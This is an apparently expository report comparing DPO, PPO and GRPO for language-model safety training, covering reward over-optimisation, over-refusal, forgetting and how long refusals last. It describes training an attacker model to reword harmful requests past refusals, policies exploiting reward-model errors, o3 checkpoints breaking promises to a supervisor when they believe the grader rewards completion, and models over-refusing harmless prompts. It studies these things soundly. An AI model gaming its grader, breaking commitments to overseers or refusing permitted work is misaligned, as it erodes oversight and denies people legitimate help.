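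During training, the loss can fall and the gap between the two responses can widen even as the chosen response becomes less likely, so it helps to plot the two log-probabilities separately. A loss near zero within the first few steps suggests that the model has found a shortcut for telling the responses apart. If the chosen responses are losing probability, developers can see what is replacing them by sampling from the current model at regular intervals, on both harmful and harmless prompts. They can compare both refusal rates with those of the SFT model and read some of the answers. The drop needs no repair if the model now refuses a phishing request more politely, but a usable phishing template is a reason to stop the run and fix the preference pairs.

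## What goes wrong when the model learns from its own samples?

Training on fresh samples avoids the stale and mismatched pairs behind many of DPO's failures. But it needs samples that differ in quality and scores that rank them correctly. If all the samples for a prompt are equally bad, the policy learns nothing from them, and if the scores are wrong, it can become very good at producing the responses they wrongly favour.

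### Groups with equal rewards

A GRPO group whose responses all earn the same reward has no effect beyond the KL penalty. Suppose that the policy refuses a particular attack with probability $p$, and that a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer 0. A group of $G$ responses then contains both outcomes with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Refusal rate | Groups of 8 with both outcomes (%) | Groups of 64 with both outcomes (%) |
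|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 2% or 98% | 15 | 73 |
| 10% or 90% | 57 | 99.9 |
| 50% | 99 | 100 |

A model that refuses an attack 2 per cent of the time produces at least one refusal in only 15 per cent of groups of 8. A single refusal among eight responses has a large effect, because its advantage is +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each harmful answer. If such updates raise the refusal rate to 10 per cent, more than half of the groups contain a refusal to learn from, and learning speeds up. Learning is therefore slowest at the start, especially for the most effective attacks.

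The signal fades again near the end of training. Once the model refuses 98 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of groups of 8 samples contain only refusals. The remaining failures still matter, because an attacker who sends the same prompt 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

DPO on fresh samples has the same limitation, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip such prompts. The problem is less obvious in PPO. If the value model predicts a reward of 0.3 and every answer to an attack scores 0, the update makes all those answers less likely. But it doesn't show the model what to write instead, and the effect disappears once the value model predicts 0. Offline DPO avoids the problem because a stored pair can always include a refusal.

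### Finding refusals and making them consistent

A successful attack is usually one that the model rarely refuses, so training against it starts near the top of that table. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first used GRPO to train a separate 14-billion-parameter model, without showing it any known jailbreaks, to reword harmful requests so that Llama would answer them. They then trained Llama with GRPO on about 800 successful rewordings and about 800 original requests that it already refused. A harmful answer received a reward of 0 and a refusal received $0.55+0.45Q$, where $Q$ is a judge model's rating of the refusal's quality, from 0 to 1.

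After GRPO, Llama refused 48 per cent of the rewordings, up from 0. It could have learned from the rewordings only if it sometimes refused them during sampling, because it learns nothing from a group whose responses all score 0. A measured rate of 0 doesn't rule out occasional refusals. If Llama refused 2 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent of the groups of six would have contained at least one refusal, or some 90 groups in each pass over the rewordings. Training on the original requests may also have carried over to the rewordings.

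Markasserithodi and colleagues blame groups with nearly equal rewards for GRPO's failure to go further. That explanation works only if refusals were spread unevenly across the rewordings. If the model had refused each rewording 48 per cent of the time, 97 per cent of groups of six would have contained both outcomes, which is close to ideal for GRPO. More likely, it refused some rewordings almost always and others almost never, or two passes over the data were too few. The researchers also believe that the original requests gave almost no signal. This is doubtful if GRPO divided by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences, because refusals of those requests scored anywhere from 0.55 to 1. Training on these differences would improve the model's refusals without making them more frequent.

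The next stage was SFT. For each rewording, the researchers sampled several answers from the GRPO-trained model at a high temperature, which makes unusual answers more common, and kept the best refusal. If none of the answers was a refusal, another language model supplied one. They added refusals of the original requests and ordinary helpful answers in equal parts.

The finished model resisted attack methods not used in its training. StrongREJECT scores run from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Across five attack methods, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the model refused 79 per cent of prompts produced by AutoDAN, a genetic search, up from 38 per cent. Against PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal, the refusal rate stayed at 11 per cent. The model also refused more than half of XSTest's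 harmless prompts. Two further rounds of attack and defence lowered the average StrongREJECT score to 0.115.

These results fit the idea that GRPO finds refusals and SFT then makes them consistent, but they don't establish it. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no refusal rate for the same rewordings after SFT and no result for SFT without GRPO. Some of the improvement could come from the refusals that the other language model wrote.

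The choice of attacks had a clearer effect. When the researchers repeated both stages with stored PAIR attacks in place of the rewordings, the average score fell by 29 per cent instead of 43. Training a second model to produce attacks can uncover new ones, which sampling the first model's responses doesn't do.

### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses all get the same reward and samples replacements, so that every group in a batch contributes to the update. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) applied DAPO to a guard model, which classifies users' prompts as safe or harmful. The guard, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote its reasoning, the user's intent and a label. The reward was the product of scores for format, label, length and intent, so a wrong label made the whole reward 0.

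In many groups, every sample scored 0. DAPO kept rejecting these groups and generating replacements until it reached its generation limit, which ended training early. Ordinary GRPO also learned little from such groups, but it continued to the next prompts.

Stopping early made little difference to F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Averaged over five benchmarks, F1 was 0.824 for DAPO and 0.836 for GRPO. DAPO also changes the clip and the way the loss averages over tokens, and those changes may explain even this small gap.

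The starting model also affected the reward signal. When Ferrao and colleagues ran GRPO on a guard model that had already been through SFT, it kept using the short format it had learned and left out the required reasoning. It earned almost no reward for several passes over the data before eventually recovering to reach an F1 of 0.826. SFT before reinforcement learning can evidently remove the variety that reinforcement learning needs in its samples.

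DPO reached 0.812 in its selected run and averaged 0.795 over ten sets of preference pairs. Sampling may not explain all of GRPO's lead over DPO, because only the GRPO model reasoned before answering and the two methods started from different models.

### How sampling finds a reward model's errors

Suppose a policy answers the phishing prompt with a plain refusal 50 per cent of the time, a complete email 49 per cent, and an apology followed by a usable template 1 per cent. The reward model correctly scores the refusal 1 and the email 0, but mistakenly scores the template 1.2. The table shows the policy that maximises the shared objective at different values of $\beta$.

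| $\beta$ | Average score from the reward model | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.51 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 14.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 12.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 52.2 |
| 0.02 | 1.20 | 99.8 |

The table shows over-optimisation. The reward model's score rises with each row, while the share of harmful answers falls to about 6 per cent and then climbs to almost 100. The score rises at first because the policy stops writing the email, which the reward model correctly scores low. After that, the policy can raise its score only by writing the template.

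The reward model's error affects training when the policy samples the template. If the policy writes the template 1 per cent of the time, it appears in about 8 per cent of groups of eight. When the other seven responses are plain refusals, the template has the highest score in the group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the mistaken lead of 0.2 gives the template an advantage of +2.65, the same as one refusal grouped with seven emails would get. A response that the reward model underrates usually does less damage, because the policy stops writing it.

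Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with one reward model playing the part of human judgement. They used its labels to train an imperfect copy, then optimised against the copy with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The first model's score followed predictable curves, whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the copy. For reinforcement learning, the change in that score is

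$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the imperfect reward model and the amount of data it learned from. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and $R$ returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The formula therefore predicts that a policy loses its entire gain when its KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the value at the peak.

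*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common explanations for reward overoptimisation. On-policy training keeps producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model may overrate some of them. The reward model can also learn accidental patterns, such as scoring longer answers higher, that make its scores wrong even for responses similar to its training data.

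A KL penalty limits the damage from unfamiliar responses, because it is largest for those the reference policy rarely writes. In the phishing example, the penalty is $\beta\log 100$ for always writing the template and $\beta\log 2$ for always refusing, a difference of about $3.9\beta$. This outweighs the template's mistaken lead of 0.2 as long as $\beta$ is above about 0.05. If the reference policy had written the template a quarter of the time, $\beta$ would have to be above about 0.29. The penalty therefore gives much weaker protection against errors on common responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that a KL penalty alone has not been enough to stop policies from exploiting reward models.

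Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. The attacking model in Markasserithodi and colleagues' experiment could have exploited its reward by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that Llama would answer. Its reward therefore multiplied a score for getting past the refusal by a score for preserving the original intent, so failing at either gave 0. The guard model's reward used multiplication for the same reason. But multiplying scores produces more zeros, which makes groups with equal rewards more common.

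### DPO over-optimises too

Offline DPO can't find a reward model's errors by sampling, but it still over-optimises. Tang and colleagues found the same for IPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, another offline loss, with seven values of $\beta$ for each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

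For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed the model to move far from the reference model, performance peaked after the first quarter of a single pass over the data. IPO and the largest model were less affected. Gao's formula fitted the win rates well, even though none of these runs had a separate reward model. A length penalty changed the balance between KL divergence and quality but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

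The decline is hard to detect from the training metrics of a DPO run. Rafailov and colleagues found that the loss had little relation to the quality of the policy's summaries, and nor did the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs. The accuracy finding matches Tang's result.

As in Xu's counterexample, this happens because very different policies can fit the same pairs. That example needed a response that always won its comparisons, but ordinary disagreement between labellers is enough. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, one labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the two responses equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) therefore fit the labels equally well, although the second gives a third response, which is not in the data, 90 per cent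 of the time.

PPO can get worse by moving towards responses that the reward model overrates, while DPO can get worse by moving probability to responses that nothing has scored. Rafailov and colleagues tested only offline methods, so their results don't show whether online or offline training over-optimises more, but Tang's comparison generally favoured online training. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's 2026 experiments, Llama-3.1, a newer model, lost quality at a low $\beta$, which fits the pattern for DPO.

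### Learning what the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a faulty reward without representing the grader, but a more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

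To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, the model might have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing, and the result would have been ambiguous.

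Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The models came from early and late in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion (%) | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty (%) |
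|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The large change at the late checkpoint came from the belief that honesty was rewarded, since the model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as when it believed that completion was rewarded. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is a weak basis for safety when the grader is absent or mistaken.

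The same contrast appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as the run went on, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their preferences among the other three changed much less. The researchers checked whether later models were better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that this didn't explain the trend.

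Training that rewards cheating can make a model more sensitive to the grader. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferred way of building lists in code. A version trained to exploit flaws in its rewards shifted by 86 points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but did not find it. Reward-seeking may depend on the model or on how much reinforcement learning it receives, but two model families are too few to tell.

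Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a more general account of how a trait can spread when no reward targets it. They show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes the process. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $w(y)$, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[z]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[z]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[(w-1)z]=\text{Cov}(w,z)$$

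The last step holds because the new probabilities sum to one, so the average of $w$ is 1. Suppose that half of a policy's answers to the phishing prompt are refusals, and that 60 per cent of the refusals but 20 per cent of the emails compliment the user. Compliments then appear in 40 per cent of answers. If training raises the refusal rate to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, $w$ is 1.8 for refusals and 0.2 for emails, and the covariance is 0.16. Compliments now appear in 56 per cent of answers, although the reward did not depend on them. Reasoning about the grader could become more common in the same way if it tends to appear in high-scoring responses.

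In Soubki and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked the measured changes in traits. But the simple equation holds for any change in a policy's probabilities, including changes caused by DPO. The methods differ in which responses they make more likely, and therefore in which traits become more common along with those responses.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces another framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the model being trained rarely reasons that way at first. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect this: following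 the grader's preferences earns high scores in many environments.

None of this shows that DPO would be safer. Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiment compares stages of one reinforcement learning run, without a DPO run for comparison, and van der Weij and colleagues' framework is about reinforcement learning and doesn't compare it with DPO. However, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that on-policy training was more likely than offline DPO to produce deception that a lie detector missed.

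Offline DPO may encourage reward-seeking less, because no grader scores the model's own attempts during training. However, if the chosen responses in its dataset contain reasoning about graders, DPO can make that reasoning more common too. DPO on fresh samples lacks even this partial protection, because a grader picks the winner from responses the model has just written.

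## What does the choice do to the rest of the model, and does the safety last?

An attack success rate measures only how often a model complies with harmful requests at the time of the test. Safety training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, lose earlier skills or write with less variety, and later fine-tuning can make it stop refusing harmful requests.

### Where over-refusal comes from

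Suppose a model can't yet tell a request for a phishing email from the office manager's question about what such emails look like, so it has a single refusal rate for both. Let a share $h$ of these prompts be harmful, and let the reward be 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Refusing then earns $h$ on average and answering earns $1-h$. If the reference policy refuses half the time, the best refusal rate under the shared objective is

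$$\sigma\Big(\frac{2h-1}{\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and only harmful training prompts, the model refuses more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the office manager almost never gets an answer. The refusal rate falls to 88 per cent when 60 per cent of the prompts are harmful, and to 12 per cent when 40 per cent are. A model could do better by learning to tell the two requests apart, but training rewards this only if it includes both. DPO has the same limitation, because if every chosen response is a refusal, a policy that always refuses fits every pair.

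Adding just any harmless prompts may not be enough. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with SFT on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples. In a second version, the safety examples included reasoning about whether the request was harmful. A third version used the offline method ORPO. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused.

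| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Four fifths of the SFT prompts were harmless, yet the SFT models refused between 36 and 62 per cent of the harmless test prompts. Ordinary instructions rarely look dangerous, so the harmless training prompts probably gave the models little practice with borderline cases. Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and almost eliminated it in Gemma.

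ORPO had lower over-refusal and attack success rates than plain SFT, so a safer model need not refuse more harmless requests. However, ORPO and SFT were trained on different data, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test DPO, PPO or GRPO. They also counted refusals by matching phrases, which can miscount unusually worded responses.

Graded rewards help when all the answers are safe but some are more useful than others. Suppose GRPO samples three curt refusals and one good explanation in reply to the office manager. A reward that checks only for harm gives all four a 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. If a curt refusal earns 0.5 instead, the update makes the explanation more likely. DPO can train the same preference with pairs in which a safe explanation is preferred to a refusal. But a grader that rewards useful detail may also overrate a phishing template.

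The earlier comparisons on XSTest don't consistently favour either family. DPO tied with GRPO. SafeDPO refused more harmless prompts than the PPO-based Safe RLHF but gave fewer harmful answers.

### Why do a model's own samples keep it close to its starting point?

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. Safety training can damage a model's other abilities this way, and later training can make the model less safe. The main experiments on forgetting compare reinforcement learning with SFT, not with DPO.

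Suppose a model responds to the phishing prompt with a curt refusal 30 per cent of the time, refuses with advice 10 per cent of the time, and writes the email 60 per cent of the time. Either refusal earns a reward of 1. The model can become perfectly safe on this prompt by dropping the email and keeping the two refusals in their old proportions, 75 to 25. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If another author's dataset contains only refusals with advice, a model that imitates it perfectly always gives that answer, and its divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

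Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved that the first solution is the closest one possible. Among all policies that always earn a reward of 1, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,r(x,y')}$$

for rewards of 0 or 1. On-policy training tends towards this solution because it makes successful responses more likely in proportion to how often the model already writes them. The full theorem assumes a convex set of available policies, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Neural networks don't generally satisfy that condition.

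To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried many settings for both SFT and GRPO, and left the KL penalty out of GRPO. They then used six benchmarks of earlier abilities to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left the earlier abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

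The KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting well. A quadratic curve explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-classification experiment. This divergence averages over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. In the image experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so training on external data doesn't have to cause more forgetting if the data are close enough to what the model would already do.

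### What does this imply for DPO?

The closest evidence on DPO comes from SimPO, a related method that also learns from stored pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a method that imitated the model's own correct answers caused little forgetting, while SFT and SimPO caused more. Since GRPO and SimPO lower the probability of bad responses and the other two don't, the source of the responses explains this pattern better than the negative gradient.

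SimPO differs from DPO, though, in having no reference policy. Its loss therefore doesn't measure movement from the starting model, whereas DPO's loss does so at least for the stored responses. The SimPO positives also came from the SFT data and the negatives from an external model. The result is a reason to expect DPO on other models' responses to cause more forgetting than GRPO, but it doesn't measure the difference. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models, however, found DPO much more resistant to forgetting than SFT, even when general data was mixed into SFT.

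Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, examined forgetting on a wider range of tasks, again without DPO. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The gain is the improvement on the new task in percentage points. The drop is the average loss on the other tasks, also in percentage points, so a negative drop means the average improved.

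| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

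GRPO differs from SFT in more than the source of its responses, so Chen and colleagues tested the other differences separately. Removing the KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's advantage calculation, learned less but also forgot little. Training on the model's own samples is therefore the most likely reason that GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT.

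Those samples have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. SFT still caused severe forgetting when the starting model wrote all the answers before training, but little or none when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data. By analogy, DPO may still cause forgetting if the reference policy wrote all the pairs before training, while semi-online DPO may get most of the benefit without sampling at every step. This needs a direct test, because DPO's reference policy and negative gradient could change the result.

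The two studies disagree somewhat about KL divergence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. For a small Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on the model's own answers produced less divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a bigger drop (34.6 points against 28.9). KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace tests of the abilities developers want to keep.

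Two of the five tasks in each average drop were safety tests, so GRPO seems to have preserved safety reasonably well here. In one of Lu's small OLMo models, however, refusals fell by 17 points during GRPO training on arithmetic. A loss that large on both safety tests would have added 6.8 points to the average drop. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with Countdown and again found that the version with extra safety text before SFT kept its refusals better. Whether an ability is at risk therefore depends on how firmly the model had learned it, as well as on the later training method.

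On-policy training can still cause forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning preserved an old skill when the policy could represent the old and new skills separately. When a single bell curve had to represent both, it caused slightly more forgetting than imitation did. It also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

Two later comparisons support the case for fresh responses, though neither used DPO. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained on-policy learned a coding task better and forgot less than one trained with SFT on successful answers from a teacher version of itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a smaller effect in safety training. Three Gemma and Gemini models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,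 after training on fresh responses than after SFT on stale ones.

### Why are formulaic refusals easy to lose?

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the wording of refusals affects how long safety lasts. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in only about 1 per cent of answers to them.

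A refusal is called an *outlier mode* if the original model assigns it a low probability and it hardly varies with the prompt. A model can learn to produce a fixed refusal whenever a request looks harmful, without connecting the refusal to what the request asks for. Later training on ordinary instructions can overwrite that narrow behaviour.

The experiments fit this account but don't prove it. Llama-3-8B learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. For the same harmful prompts, a fixed refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large as a natural response did. But the natural responses were longer, more varied and more likely under the model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length, variety and likelihood.

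Their method, NEST, makes safe responses more natural. For SFT, an instruction-tuned model writes answers that explain why a request is harmful. For DPO, the model to be trained first writes 50 responses to each prompt. As in Safe RLHF, a reward model gives each response a score $r$ and a cost model gives it a cost $c$. NEST takes the safe response with the lowest product $rc$ as the preferred one. For example, a curt refusal with $r=0.5$ and $c=-4$ has a product of −2, while a useful warning about phishing with $r=3$ and $c=-2$ has a product of −6, so NEST prefers the warning. The rejected response is the most harmful one in the sample, or a poor safe one if none is harmful.

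### How much safety survives later fine-tuning?

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on NEST pairs with DPO on the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, each followed by SFT on Alpaca's general instructions. GPT-4o scored responses to harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage it rated harmful.

| Model | DPO pairs | After DPO | After later SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Dataset | 0.1 | 75.4 |
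| Mistral-7B-Instruct | NEST | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3 | 86.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | NEST | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | NEST | 3.5 | 45.8 |

The NEST models ended up 2 to 4 points safer, but Mistral lost most of its safety with either kind of pair. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the harmful rate rose slightly or moderately more with NEST than with the dataset pairs, so NEST's final advantage came from starting safer. These results modestly support the claim that natural DPO responses make safety last longer.

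The experiment changed the source of the responses and also how the researchers selected and labelled them. For Alpaca-7B, the source changed very little, because that model had generated the original pairs.

A more controlled test drew every chosen response from the same pool of Alpaca samples and compared ways of selecting them, including by *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. After later SFT, models trained on the safe responses with the lowest perplexity gave harmful answers 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent for those with the highest perplexity and 61.0 per cent for safe responses chosen at random. NEST's own selection rule gave 60.8 per cent, almost the same as random selection. Avoiding safe responses with high perplexity evidently matters more for durability than sampling them from the model.

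The SFT version showed a larger effect. After further training on mathematics, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 60.6 to 16.2 per cent with fixed refusals and from 67.7 to 34.2 per cent with NEST. Over-refusal before the mathematics training was similar, at 9.2 per cent with fixed refusals and 9.6 per cent with NEST, so NEST's better retention didn't come from refusing more overall.

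PPO and GRPO reinforce refusals that the model already writes, which might help those refusals last. But they can also make one high-scoring refusal dominate, which would bring back the formulaic pattern. The researchers leave tests of both methods to future work.

DPO can retain more safety after further fine-tuning than some alternatives. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared it with methods that steer a model by changing its internal activations. After fine-tuning on harmless data, DPO still had the lowest attack success rates under two jailbreaks. Under one that tells the model not to use refusal phrases, its rate rose by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for the best-performing steering method. The fine-tuning also restored some of the general knowledge and coding ability that the model had lost during DPO training.

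The method used for later training affects safety too. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safe chat models on harmless tasks and report that attack success rose most steeply with SFT and DPO as the amount of data grew. The evidence against DPO is less clear in the averages. On mathematics, the average attack success rate across all data sizes was 8.5 per cent for SFT, 9.1 for DPO, 6.8 for ORPO and 11.5 for SFT with a KL penalty. On the other three tasks, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

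ORPO's advantage may also come with lower mathematics accuracy. At the largest data size, its attack success rate was 8.7 per cent and its mathematics accuracy was 60.0 per cent. The figures were 9.3 and 73.5 per cent for *inoculation prompting*, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model associates it with those requests. The experiment didn't include PPO or GRPO. A fair test of durability would be to train one model for safety with DPO and another with PPO or GRPO, then fine-tune both in the same way.

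### Variety and performance on new subjects

Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. They scored variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between summaries. The score fell from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24 after DPO.

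When the preferred responses came from a larger teacher model, variety fell much further. Offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. The DPO model often copied the teacher's stock opening, "The article discusses". Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO and GRPO's greater variety to the KL penalty and to training on the model's own samples. Low variety isn't necessarily harmful in refusals, but Zhang's results suggest that a model may lose refusals more easily if they follow a few formulas.

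The same study tested whether training on one subject carried over to another. After training on Reddit summaries, Llama-3.1-8B had these win rates against human-written summaries.

| Method | Reddit (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO did much better than the other two methods on Reddit and about as well as them on news, so its win rate fell the most between the two, by 32 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this drop that DPO over-specialised, but it did not transfer to news any worse than the other methods.

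Safety results depended strongly on the starting model. SFT on a teacher's answers made OLMo-3-7B's responses to questions about violence safe 95.6 per cent of the time. Adding DPO lowered the rate to 63.1 per cent, while GRPO reached 96.0 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO and GRPO both stayed above 95 per cent, but PPO did badly. The DPO pairs preferred the teacher's answer to one from the original dataset, a mismatch like those in *More is Less*. This mismatch can't fully explain the OLMo result, because KTO and ORPO used the same answers and stayed above 95 per cent.

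### General ability

Broader tests of chat ability show little difference between DPO, PPO and GRPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on versions of UltraFeedback. GPT-5.4-mini scored their answers on MT-Bench, which covers writing, reasoning, coding and other tasks.

| Model | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | ORPO |
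|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 | 7.35 | 5.41 |

DPO, PPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10, and none was best on all three models. With 80 scored turns per model, differences this small could easily be noise. ORPO badly damaged two models, although it had done well in Nguyen and colleagues' safety tests.

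The scores after DPO, PPO and GRPO were also close to those before training. Sinha and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights, so training for longer or updating more weights might produce larger differences between the methods. They used data that favoured good chat answers, and a dataset full of refusals could affect general ability differently.

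## What does each method cost, and what do developers use?

DPO, PPO and GRPO gave similar results in tests of general chat ability, so developers may choose among them based on the computing resources each one needs. The methods differ in how many models they keep in memory and, more importantly, in whether the policy has to generate responses during training.

### Memory

PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. GRPO drops the value model, and DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. If every model is that size, the weights alone take 64 GB for PPO, 48 GB for GRPO and 32 GB for DPO.

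DPO can also run with a single model. Its loss uses the reference policy only to get the probability of each stored response, and those probabilities don't change during training. Developers can therefore compute them before training and remove the reference policy from memory. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for an open training library, describes this option. If developers add responses or update the reference policy, they have to compute the probabilities again.

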